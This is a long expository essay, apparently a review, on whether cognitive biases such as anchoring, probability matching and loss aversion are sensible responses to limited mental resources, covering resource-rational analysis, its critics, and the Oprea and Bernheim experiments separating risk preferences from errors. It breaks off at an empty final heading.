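Anchoring is the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the initial number and adjust their estimate away from it, but stop too soon.

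Whether a person stops adjusting an estimate too soon depends on how much time and computation another adjustment would take. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, studied this trade-off between time and accuracy in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for approximating probabilities. The algorithm starts with a guess and repeatedly proposes a random change. It accepts the change if the new guess is at least as plausible, and sometimes if it is less plausible. After many steps, it visits each guess roughly in proportion to its probability. The early guesses still resemble the starting point, so statisticians usually discard them as "burn-in". A person who doesn't have time for the burn-in has to report one of those early guesses.

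As a simplified example, suppose the anchor is 20 minutes from the right answer and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The penalty is 10 points for each minute of error and 9 points for the time each adjustment takes. The first adjustment removes 4 minutes of error, which cuts the error penalty by 40 points, and the second removes 3.2 minutes, which cuts it by 32. The seventh cuts it by 10.5 points and the eighth by only 8.4, so it is best to stop after seven, with 4.2 minutes of error left. If the time penalty is 18 points, it is best to stop after four, with 8.2 minutes left. If it is 1 point, it is best to stop after seventeen, with less than half a minute left.

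People don't know how far the anchor is from the truth, so the best they can do is make a fixed number of adjustments that works well on average. This leaves the same fraction of the gap each time, so the bias grows in proportion to the distance between anchor and truth. The fraction should be larger when time is more valuable and smaller when errors are more serious.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, varied the penalties for both time and error. Participants predicted when a fictional commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable, ten earlier departures and the time he reached the stop. Each participant made 20 predictions under each of four payment schemes, which deducted either nothing or 30 points per second and either nothing or 10 points per unit of error. A prediction could earn at most 100 points, worth one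 cent. Of the 30 people recruited, 24 showed that they understood the rules.

Overall, the predictions looked as if participants had started from a delay of 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the actual departure time. How far they moved depended on the payment scheme:

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

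People adjusted less when they were charged for time and more when they were charged for errors, as the theory predicts. Both effects also appeared in a second experiment, in which the experimenters supplied the anchor.

The percentages probably exaggerate the bias. The program drew each actual departure at random from the times still possible after the commuter arrived, so even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too high for short delays and too low for long ones. The differences between payment schemes are better evidence, but they mainly show that people take more care when it earns them more, which many theories would predict without assuming an anchor. In their first experiment, Lieder and colleagues had to infer the anchor from the predictions themselves, and they acknowledge that participants' answers might only have looked like adjustments from an anchor.

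In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues looked for signs that people move from an anchor in one direction and stop early, and found none. This result counts most against Tversky and Kahneman's version. The Metropolis–Hastings version allows steps in both directions, but it still requires guesses to move away from the anchor on average as people keep thinking.

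The anchor's effect should therefore shrink, and eventually disappear, as adjusting takes less time and effort. If an irrelevant number still shifts the estimate of someone with ample time and a strong reason to be accurate, the time and effort of adjusting cannot explain the bias.

### Probability matching

Suppose a lamp lights up on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, in random order. Someone who always predicts "left" is right 70% of the time. In such experiments, people often predict "left" on only about 70% of trials, which psychologists call probability matching. This makes them right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

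Vul and colleagues explain matching as deciding on a single sample. A person who imagines one flash of the lamp, and predicts whatever comes to mind, will predict "left" 70% of the time. Anyone who takes more samples moves toward always choosing the more frequent side. If the person keeps sampling until one side is ahead by L samples, the odds of choosing "left" are

odds of choosing left = (0.7 / 0.3)ᴸ

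The person chooses left 70% of the time with a lead of one, 84% with a lead of two, and 93% with a lead of three. So matching should disappear as the number of samples grows.

The formula can also be used to estimate how many samples people took from how often they chose the better option. Vul and colleagues did this for 25 published studies and compared the estimates with the stakes, meaning the amount a person lost per choice by matching. At 10 cents per correct answer in the lamp example, always choosing left earns 7 cents on average and matching earns 5.8, so the stakes are 1.2 cents. Studies with higher stakes tended to have higher sample estimates (correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The studies also differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

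The explanation works less well when choices repeat. A single quick sample may be sensible for a one-time choice, but a matching experiment repeats the same choice, so a participant who worked out once that the left side was more common could use that conclusion on every later trial. Vul and colleagues say that people should take more samples when they can reuse them. Saving effort is therefore a poor reason on its own to draw one new sample per trial, unless people suspect that the odds keep changing.

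Category learning is a better example. Vul and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 100 people who learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. Their average answers closely matched an ideal calculation over all possible rules. Individuals' answers did not match it, and instead looked as if each person had picked one or two plausible rules and applied them to all seven objects.

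Another explanation for everyday predictions, such as how long a cake will bake, is that each person remembers only a few cases. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) reproduced people's accurate average predictions with a simple heuristic that assumes this. More time to think should help if people take too few samples from good knowledge, but if they remember too few cases, only more experience will.

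Deciding on one sample also works badly when one outcome matters far more than the others, as in Russian roulette. Vul and colleagues suggested addressing this by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often, which is the idea behind utility-weighted sampling. They also note that people seem to use many more samples, or none of these shortcuts, when they judge how similar two things are or control a movement, so the brain is apparently not always limited to a few samples.

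### Reference dependence and perseveration

People also have a limited capacity to represent information, however long they think. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) reviews two biases that may result from this limit.

Reference dependence means judging something by comparison with what one is used to. A $50 bill seems high in a café and low in an expensive restaurant. Suppose the brain can distinguish only a limited number of levels of value. To tell common values apart, it should spend most of those levels on the range where values usually fall. When the levels are numerous, the best scale is approximately

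r(x) = F(x)

where F(x) is the share of values in the person's environment that are no higher than x. If 10% of a person's restaurant bills are below $20 and 90% are below $40, the step from $20 to $40 takes up 80% of the scale. A step from $100 to $120 takes up almost none of it, so the person barely notices the difference. In experiments that Bhui and colleagues cite, people were indeed less sensitive to differences between values far from the usual range, and less sensitive overall when values varied more.

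More capacity should reduce the mistakes, because each level then covers a narrower band of values and the person confuses fewer of them. But the scale would not necessarily become straight, because the formula describes a scale that has many levels and still bends to fit the environment. The claim that the scale is optimal is also less certain than the comparison effect itself. Bhui and colleagues cite evidence that a model in which people rank a value against a few remembered ones predicts choices with real rewards better than models that maximize accuracy or reward. The scale also doesn't show whether loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is an error or a preference.

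Perseveration is repeating a familiar action even when another would now be better. Bhui and colleagues explain it as a way to save on information about the current situation. The more closely a person's actions follow the details of each situation, the more information they have to process. The best compromise between reward and information for two actions, A and B, is

P(A) = logistic(β(v(A) − v(B)) + ln(h / (1 − h)))

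Here v(A) and v(B) are the values of the two actions in the current situation, and h is the share of all occasions on which the person chooses A. The formula adds a term for habit to the preference formula used to train reward models. In this version, β measures how much a more detailed picture of the situation is worth relative to the time and computation needed to form it.

Suppose a commuter drives the same route on 80% of days, but another route is better today by 1 unit of value. With β = 1, the commuter takes the usual route with a probability of 60%. With β = 3, that falls to 17%. (The calculation holds the 80% fixed, although a commuter with a higher β would also form different habits.) Perseveration should therefore fade as information becomes easier to process or mistakes become more serious. A simple habit that strengthens with every repetition would also produce perseveration,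 but that explanation gives no reason to expect the commuter to switch more readily when the stakes rise.

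## Errors that limited resources do not excuse

To show that a bias is a defect, a researcher has to find another procedure that the same person could have used for the same goals in the same environment, with a better balance of accuracy and effort. A shopper who adds up a bill by rounding every price down to the dollar will always underestimate it. Rounding to the nearest dollar takes about the same effort and removes most of the error, so rounding down is a defect unless the shopper wants a low estimate.

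People can also do badly by carrying out a good procedure imprecisely. The shopper might round correctly but sometimes skip an item, and better rounding rules won't fix that. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) recommends fitting models with every combination of good or poor strategy and precise or imprecise execution, to find out which is responsible for the errors.

The hardest part of judging whether limited resources excuse an error is usually establishing what resources the person had. This was a main point of dispute in 2020, when Lieder and Griffiths published their case for resource-rational analysis alongside commentaries and a reply.

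### Fatal lapses and trainable limits

Davis and Marcus (2020) argue in *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations* that some errors are far too harmful to be justified by the effort they save. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and airline pilots use checklists because memory is too unreliable when lives depend on it. People drive drunk, and hundreds have died taking selfies. Habits that kill people cannot be explained by Lieder and Griffiths's suggestion that irrational beliefs can persist where they have little effect on important decisions, as with beliefs about astronomy.

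Lieder and Griffiths reply that they judge a mental procedure by its average performance over all the situations a person might meet. Since deciding how much to think also takes computation, even the best possible mind would sometimes act too fast or think too long, so a few bad cases cannot refute their theory.

Judging a procedure by its average results over a lifetime is a fair answer to an argument from anecdotes, but that average includes the fatal cases too. Suppose a five-second check before each parachute jump prevents one death in 100,000 jumps. The checks take about 139 hours in all, and the person they save may have decades left to live. A parachutist who skips the check is using a worse procedure even on average. This standard also makes a bias harder to defend, because anyone who calls the bias sensible on these grounds has to estimate how the underlying procedure performs across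 a whole life, and researchers usually have results from only a few laboratory tasks.

Davis and Marcus also point to the method of loci, in which a person imagines placing items along a familiar route and later retraces the route to recall them. With practice, people can far exceed ordinary memory limits, so those limits cannot be fixed properties of neurons. Lieder and Griffiths agree that neural capacity alone does not explain memory failures. They suggest that human memory is suited to problems that mattered during evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people. That might explain why someone can recognize hundreds of former schoolmates but not remember a ten-digit passport number.

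Still, an untrained memory is not necessarily a defect, because training takes time. If the method takes 20 hours to learn and saves ten seconds a day, a person needs almost 20 years to recover the time. A student who saves an hour a day recovers it in 20 days.

The budget therefore depends on the period under consideration. Musslick and Masís point out in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* that cognitive scientists do not agree on what the mind's limits are, and that people can loosen some of them by learning. Some limits may result from a sensible trade-off. For example, people cannot follow two conversations at once, even though the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. Musslick and Masís suggest that this is because both conversations need the same language system, but that sharing the system also makes language faster to learn. A person has to take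 such limits as given over the next minute but can change some of them over a year, so failing to practice may be a defect even if no single lapse of memory is.

### The charge that any behavior fits

Resource-rational analysis lets researchers revise the limits they assume until a model fits. In *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) argues that finding such a fit is not very difficult for most laboratory tasks. For example, people tend to give stated probabilities too little weight. This could be because they make the best possible decisions from a distorted impression of the probabilities, or because their impression is less distorted but their decision rule is poor. Rahnev argues that a claim that people are rational needs a model specified in advance, with nothing left to adjust, and that very few studies provide one.

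Rahnev adds that the full standard is impossible to apply because it averages over the environments that shaped a person's mind, including those of distant ancestors, and nobody could describe them all.

The conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem, shows how freely such explanations multiply. Sanborn and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint*, list three resource-based explanations for biases of this kind:

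- People average the probabilities of the parts, which can be more accurate than the correct rule when their estimates of the parts are noisy. If "bank teller" seems 5% likely and "feminist" 80%, the average for "feminist bank teller" is 42.5%, far above 5%.
- People's judgments follow the mathematics of quantum probability, which takes less capacity to represent many events.
- People imagine a small number of cases, because each one takes time and effort.

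Sanborn and colleagues favor sampling, but they think the three assumed limits are probably incompatible and that only experiments can decide between them. So probably at most one of these explanations is right, even though each makes the fallacy look sensible. Being able to explain a bias this way is therefore weak evidence that the bias is sensible.

In *The importance of constraints on constraints*, Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) raise a related worry that researchers assume a different limit in each area, such as time for decisions, storage for memory and effort for language. They recommend using one limit throughout, the amount of information a person can carry forward. Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits are on how much computing a person can do with information, rather than on how much of it they can hold.

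Lieder and Griffiths, however, mostly concede to Rahnev. They treat bounded optimality as a research method, so they claim only that its successes show the assumption is useful. They agree that those successes could not prove it true, even if people were perfectly resource-rational. They also accept that researchers may publish mainly the analyses that work, although they have seen no evidence of this.

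These concessions protect the method, but they leave little basis for using it to call a bias sensible. Lieder and Griffiths say that a heuristic derived from assumed limits becomes a standard for judging people only when researchers have established those limits empirically. Until then, they would test the model on behavior it was not built to explain. The sampling account of extreme events can't yet serve as such a standard, because it relies on an estimated number of samples, not a measured one. And if failed analyses tend to go unpublished, a long list of biases with resource-rational explanations doesn't show what share of all biases is sensible.

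### Measured gaps from the optimum

In a few simple tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible behavior with no adjustable parameters. *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents* (Holmes and Cohen, 2014) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly judged, for example, whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and each block of trials lasted a fixed time, so the only penalty for an error was the time it took.

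The standard model of such decisions is drift diffusion. A person adds up noisy evidence and answers once the lead of one option over the other reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes answers slower and more accurate. The threshold that earns the most money satisfies

T / D = 1 / [1 / (e · ln((1 − e) / e)) + 1 / (1 − 2e)]

where *e* is the error rate, T is the average decision time and D is the rest of each round, including the wait for the next display. The difficulty of the task does not appear in the formula, so researchers can compare people and tasks on one curve. Someone with a 10% error rate, for instance, should spend 17% as long deciding as on the rest of the round.

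Suppose the rest of each round takes two seconds, and the dots are just hard enough that the best threshold gives 10% errors. The model then predicts these results for a seven-minute block:

| Threshold | Error rate | Time per decision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the best | 25% | 0.11 s | 149 |
| Best | 10% | 0.34 s | 161 |
| 25% too high | 6% | 0.47 s | 160 |
| Twice the best | 1% | 0.84 s | 146 |

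A person who sets the threshold at twice its best value hardly ever makes an error but earns less than someone who is wrong a tenth of the time.

Across two experiments with a total of 80 participants, the 30% who earned the most came close to the curve. Most of the others were slower and more accurate than was best for their earnings, even though they had been told to maximize them. Their typical fault was gathering too much evidence before deciding, although people are better known for thinking too little. They could have used a lower evidence threshold, which would have taken less time and earned them more, so this is a good candidate for a defect.

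Several explanations could still excuse the error. The participants may have liked being right, so tests are needed to separate errors from preferences. They may also have misjudged how long the waits were. Someone who is unsure about the waits and guards against the worst case should take longer over each decision. Balci and colleagues, whose experiment Holmes and Cohen also review, checked the timing explanation by giving 17 people at least 13 sessions of practice and a separate test of how well they judged time. Those who judged time poorly were further from the optimum. Poor timing is the kind of independently measured limit that Lieder and Griffiths ask for, but it accounted for only part of the gap.

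With practice, the average participant reached the curve on the easier displays but remained too slow on the two hardest. In one of these, the dots had no common direction, so the best policy was to guess immediately. Holmes and Cohen report that participants behaved as if they had settled on a single threshold for all the displays, which earned almost as much as adjusting it for each one. If adjusting takes effort, participants may have been optimizing. But Balci and colleagues did not measure that effort, and Holmes and Cohen call for an independent assessment of it. Until there is one, the effort is the kind of adjustable assumption that Rahnev objects to.

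Being slow early in practice might also have helped people earn more later. According to *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (2023), a learner who can improve with practice should count future rewards as well, even if that means earning less now. The benchmark is also open to question because, as *Of monkeys and men* (2015) points out, these studies assumed a threshold that stays constant during each decision. They therefore do not show how close people came to the best policy with a changing threshold, although the difference in earnings might be small.

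A newer experiment also found people holding out too long. In *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* (2021), participants saw up to five numbers, one at a time, and could accept only one. Each number was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 150. The fifth number is worth 75 on average, so a person should accept the fourth only if it is above 75. Working backward gives thresholds of about 94 for the third number, 104 for the second and 111 for the first. Participants' thresholds were higher than the optimal ones. However, nobody had told them the range, and a person who thinks 300 might come up has good reason to wait. The calculation also leaves out the effort of deciding, so it shows how far participants were from the ordinary optimum, not the bounded one.

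Planning tasks give a closer measure of the bounded gap. Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time, although their individual steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Many other steps must have been nearly as good as the best ones. Similarly, in the table above, a threshold 25% too high lowers earnings by only about 1%. When departures from the best strategy affect performance this little, as Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge, learning and evolution exert little pressure toward the exact optimum. We should therefore expect small gaps, and correcting them would gain people little.

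Some researchers would stop judging whether behavior is optimal, partly because of disputes over what a gap between behavior and the optimum means. Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed eight classes of suboptimal decisions in perception, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy. They advised their field to build detailed models that explain behavior across many tasks instead of asking whether it is optimal. That is good advice for explaining behavior, but anyone deciding which habits to teach or correct still needs to know which of two procedures works better.

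### Why the standard should bind anyone

Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, asks why a person ought to use a better reasoning procedure, even if researchers had measured the person's limits and found one. Defenders of resource rationality might borrow the arguments that philosophers give for maximizing expected utility, but Colombo doubts that those arguments also support resource rationality. One of them, the Dutch book argument, shows that a person whose beliefs violate the laws of probability can accept a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. This argument seems to count against resource rationality, which allows some inconsistent beliefs when making them consistent would take too much work.

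The standard could instead rest on survival and reproduction. Colombo says researchers would then have to show that people who use the recommended procedures actually survive and reproduce more. Running the same cost-benefit calculation again would be circular. He also asks how far a person may fall short of the standard before the shortfall counts as an error.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that their standard's authority comes from expected utility theory, because it picks out the mind that would serve a person best in the long run, within that person's capabilities. They add that irrationality should be judged relative to the person's goals, preferences, limits and environment, and that sweeping statements about human rationality are rather meaningless.

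The reply gives no reason to a person who doesn't already accept expected utility theory. But calling something a defect requires much less than a complete theory of rationality. If a method gets a person more of what they want for no more effort, they have a reason to use it whatever the answer to Colombo's question. The reply does require knowing what the person wants, which may differ from what helped their ancestors reproduce.

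### Outdated procedures and inferior ones

When Griffiths presented resource rationality in a 2019 talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even after hearing that it is bad for them. He said this is poor behavior but not a problem of limited calculation. Griffiths agreed that his theory does not explain every such case.

The usual explanation is that the environment changed. A forager who seldom found ripe fruit did well to eat as much as possible, but the same appetite causes harm in a supermarket. An outdated procedure like this one was as good as any alternative within the same resource limits under the old conditions, whereas an inferior procedure does worse than such an alternative even in the environment to which it is supposed to be adapted. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the procedure with the alternative under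 both the old and the new conditions. If the alternative does better only under the new ones, the procedure is outdated.

The remedies can differ too. When people's strategy is a good one for their resources, Griffiths prefers to change their surroundings rather than how they reason. Axelrod added that one can also change the resources. For example, a person who has learned calculus can think about rates of change in a way that others cannot. If a procedure is inferior, the direct remedy is to teach the better one.

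An outdated procedure can still be a defect today, depending partly on what people know. Axelrod's eaters have received the relevant information. If they want to stay healthy, and a simple rule such as not keeping sweets at home would help with little effort, the history of their appetite explains the habit without making it sensible. Lieder and Griffiths explain poor memory for passport numbers by appealing to past environments, and that explanation has the same limitation.

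Claims about the past also need evidence, or researchers can adjust them as freely as claims about mental limits. Lieder and Griffiths say that evolutionary explanations work only if the assumed environment is accurate and the pressure to adapt was strong and lasted long enough. Researchers also cannot assume that evolution found the best procedure for past conditions. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) proves that the problem evolution would have to solve to produce resource-rational minds is intractable, meaning roughly that no method can solve every case of it in a reasonable time. Evolution could still have found good procedures, but researchers have to show this case by case.

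Mismatch can also occur within an experiment. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* (2022) cautions that participants may be using mechanisms that evolved for life outside the laboratory instead of trying to solve the experimenter's problem. The participants whose data it discusses received no reward.

Confirmation bias is more plausibly an inferior procedure. Some researchers have defended it as rational, but Davis and Marcus observe that the defense covers only a narrow version, the habit of testing what one's current theory predicts. That can be the best strategy for testing a law that has no exceptions. The term usually also covers noticing and remembering evidence for a belief while ignoring or forgetting evidence against it, as in Davis and Marcus's example of a person who believes the moon landings were faked.

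A resource-rational person might well spend no time examining a belief that has little effect on daily life, and so remain mistaken. But this does not explain someone who spends hundreds of hours on the subject and examines only one side. Dividing the same hours between both sides would take no more time and would probably bring the person closer to the truth. Limited resources are therefore a poor excuse, unless the person wants something other than the truth, such as the company of people who share the belief.

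## Telling an error from a preference

The same behavior can be an error for one person and a sensible choice for another who wants something different. Suppose someone refuses a coin flip that pays $15 on heads and costs $10 on tails. Refusing gives up $2.50 on average. She may have judged the bet badly, or she may dislike losing so much that refusing is right for her. Researchers need to know what she wants before they can call her choice an error, but they learn what people want mainly from what people choose.

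### Improvable choices and mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "error". A choice is improvable if a planner would choose differently given the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect method for finding the best option. It is a mistake only if it is still wrong after accounting for the effort that thinking takes the person.

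Suppose comparing 40 phone plans would take a customer five hours and save her $20. If her time is worth more than $4 an hour, taking the first decent plan isn't a mistake. She could still get a better plan, because a comparison service could do the work once and reuse it for a million customers. An AI that learned from her choice would learn which plan she could find quickly, which may not be the plan that serves her best.

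Bernheim and colleagues prefer to speak of improvable choices because it is so hard to establish whether a shortcut was the best one available. They describe the best choice as the solution to

max over x ∈ X of u(F(· | x, I))

Here X is the set of options, and F(· | x, I) gives the probabilities of the possible consequences if the person picks option x, given information I. The function u ranks those prospects by the person's own goals. People can go wrong in three ways:

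- They misunderstand the problem, because they overlook options or have false beliefs about the consequences (characterization failure).
- They misjudge their aims, and rank the prospects by some other standard than u (judgment failure).
- They understand the problem and their aims but do not pick the best option (optimization failure).

Any of these makes a person's way of deciding unreliable, even if she happens to pick the right option by luck.

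Although judgment failure is easy to define, it is very hard to prove. Bernheim and colleagues consider the claim that people drink too much soda because they give "too little weight" to their health. A critic could show that these people misunderstand the consequences because they care about their health but forget about it when they buy a drink, underestimate the risk of disease, or don't realize how much a disease would shorten their lives. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, the critic has no further facts to show that they are making a mistake.

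Optimization failure can also be hard to detect. For example, a person may find it tiring to work out how much risk she is willing to take, and so choose the option with the higher average payoff. To an economist, she would look like a perfect maximizer of expected value, although she has failed to act on her own dislike of risk.

### Riskless mirrors of risky gambles

Limited capacity may explain reference dependence, but it doesn't settle whether loss aversion is an error. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to find out by removing the risk from gambles and checking whether people still behaved as if the risk were there.

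Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Participants valued each set of boxes by choosing between it and a series of plain dollar amounts. Because a mirror involves no risk, valuing it at anything other than its exact payoff is an error, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

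With lotteries, people showed the usual "fourfold pattern". They valued likely gains at less than the average payoff and unlikely gains at more, and did the reverse with losses. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory attributes this to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, which involve no probabilities.

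Loss aversion was about 80% as strong. A mirror with 50 boxes at $14 and 50 at −$10 pays $2 for certain, so anyone who chooses nothing instead gives up $2 without avoiding any loss.

People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if the patterns came purely from a taste for or against risk. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. Arithmetic was apparently not the main difficulty, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. When Oprea tested students with five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern shrank in both versions, as we would expect if people think harder when more money is involved. At these higher stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong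 in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Oprea claims that the prices people put on lotteries are a poor guide to their attitudes to risk, not that they have no such attitudes. He also allows that the errors may be optimal once the effort of thinking is counted. He is therefore arguing that the choices could be improved, even if they aren't mistakes in the narrower sense.

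### Confusion, carelessness and averages

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that many participants had not understood the experiment. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants gave at least one wrong answer to the comprehension questions about the payment rules. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its exact payoff, but the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

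Simonsohn also argues that careless answers alone could produce the fourfold pattern. If someone picks a value at random between $0 and $25, the average answer is $12.50. That is $10 too high for a 10% chance of $25 and $10 too low for a 90% chance. Careless people would make these errors with both lotteries and mirrors, which would also explain why answers to the two were correlated. In a sign of such carelessness, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with only about 3% in earlier experiments.

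Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to the use of medians. Suppose ten people value a mirror that pays $2.50, and six say $2.50 while four say $7.50. The median is correct at $2.50, but the mean is $4.50 because all four errors are in the same direction. Oprea shows that even among participants with no wrong answers, the mean valuation of mirrors deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task. About three quarters of all deviations were in that direction, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was as strong as before.

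Means are the better measure of whether errors tend in one direction, but such a tendency is weak evidence against carelessness. On a scale from $0 to $25, nine tenths of the possible answers about a 10% chance are above the correct one, so even random errors would mostly be too high.

Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach the payment rules, and that they did. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and by the last question about mirrors the error rate had fallen by more than half. Only 10% gave answers suggesting they mistook mirrors for lotteries on all three questions that could reveal this confusion. Participants with more wrong answers also showed stronger patterns in the lotteries, where this confusion could not arise.

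This last point counts against the idea that people mistook mirrors for lotteries, but carelessness would explain it just as well. Oprea regards low effort as part of what makes lottery valuations unreliable, whereas Simonsohn calls it measurement error. Their main disagreement is over whether people were equally careless in the experiments that established prospect theory. The difference between 21% and 3% suggests they were not.

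Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show these patterns without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. The dispute depends largely on what "preference" means. Economists usually mean whatever a person's choices reveal, sensible or not. By that definition, a pattern can be a genuine risk preference even if it also appears without risk. Oprea uses the word only for preferences that should count toward a person's welfare. Wakker thinks Oprea is right under this narrower definition but says nothing new, because Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They had also based their theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, which involves no risk.

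In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea agrees that prospect theory is a descriptive theory and says he did not propose to replace it with "complexity". Both men therefore accept it as a description of what people do, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should respect the choices it describes.

### Three tests for improvable choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three methods of finding choices that could be improved, in experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. Each method is meant only to flag choices that should not count as evidence of what a person wants. A choice that passes may still be bad, and another test might catch it. Flagging a choice that was fine is therefore a more serious fault than missing a bad one.

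The main experiment had 999 participants. In a typical task, they chose between $25 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. The certain amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 below in the other half, so a person who cared only about the average payoff would choose the certain amount half the time. Participants chose it about three quarters of the time, which shows risk aversion even for small stakes.

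Other tasks cut both probabilities to a fifth, so the choice was between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. According to the independence axiom, this should make no difference, but participants chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and it is closely related to the Allais paradox.

Participants also faced riskless versions. In these, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which appeared as a formula such as 0.8 × $30, so one option was always objectively better. The researchers then applied the three methods:

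- **Characterization assessment** tests whether people understand the options. Participants filled in a table with the odds and payments of each one, and the method flags choices with a wrong table.
- **Decision confidence** relies on people's own doubts. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged ratings below 50.
- **Pattern matching** is the method Oprea used. If a pattern also appears in riskless tasks, where it must be an error, the method treats it as an error in risky tasks too.

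The methods gave three different verdicts on the same two patterns:

| Method | Comparison | Safe option chosen | Common ratio effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization assessment | Correct tables / wrong tables | 75% / 67% | 15 / 8 points | The patterns are not due to error |
| Decision confidence | Higher confidence / low confidence | 78% / 43% | 19 / −15 points | The absence of the patterns is due to error |
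| Pattern matching | Risky tasks / riskless tasks | 76% / 64% | 17 / 14 points | The patterns are due to error |

Characterization assessment is the most trustworthy of the three, but it misses many errors. In the riskless tasks, about a quarter of wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. Some of them may have distrusted their arithmetic and avoided the option that needed calculating. The method probably misses even more when there is real risk, because people then have more to understand than the odds and payments. So an error may still lie behind risk aversion, even though the method found none.

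The confidence ratings often reflected the riskiness of the chosen option rather than doubt about the choice. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for having been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, participants gave the highest rating to the riskiness of the option they had picked. A person may be unsure whether a gamble will pay off and yet quite sure that she was right to take it. For only 22% of the risky choices, a top-rated reason suggested that participants might have chosen badly, for instance by using a crude shortcut. When the researchers instead asked how certain people were that they had made their best decision given their preferences and information, that figure rose only to 38%.

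Pattern matching works only if people know that the riskless tasks are riskless. When participants had to fill in the tables before choosing, they described 12% of the riskless tasks as if they involved risk. In those tasks, they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, with a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other riskless tasks, they chose it 53% of the time, with an effect of 4 points, close to the 50% and 0 expected of people who choose correctly.

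A further experiment, with 1,200 participants, followed Oprea's design more closely. The options looked the same in both versions, and in the riskless one people received the total on all the tickets divided by 100. Three quarters of the participants again got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who got everything right behaved very differently in the two versions:

| Participants with no comprehension errors | Safe option chosen | Common ratio effect |
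|---|---|---|
| Riskless tasks | 49% | 0 points |
| Risky tasks | 81% | 16 points |

These results also bear on Oprea's suggestion that wrong answers mainly reflect low effort. If careless people took the same shortcuts everywhere, the participants who understood the rules should have been less risk averse in the real gambles. They were slightly more risk averse, although Oprea found the opposite in his own data. In the main experiment, people who had misunderstood the practice tables often later misread the riskless tasks, even after receiving corrections.

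Carelessness cannot explain the strong risk aversion in these experiments either. Participants chose between two options instead of naming a price, so random answers would have moved the share choosing each option toward 50%.

A small part of the pattern remained in some riskless tasks even when people knew there was no risk. Bernheim and colleagues tested whether wariness of arithmetic could explain this by varying which option needed calculating, with 375 more participants. In half of the tasks, people picked the better option 93% of the time when only the worse one needed calculating, but 84% of the time when only the better one did. In the other half, where the options were the other way round, there was almost no difference. The difference in the first half suggests that people are wary of their own arithmetic, which is no reason to think that their dislike of real gambles is an error.

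The study makes a stronger case than Oprea's did for treating small-stakes risk aversion as a preference, because the main evidence that it was an error disappears among people who understood the tasks. It does not prove that risk aversion is a preference, since the only one of the three methods that held up is known to miss errors. The study also provides little evidence about loss aversion, because none of the gambles in its main experiment could lose money. Oprea's mirrors remain the more direct evidence on loss aversion, despite their problems of carelessness and confusion.

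### Whether there is an error-free chooser to recover

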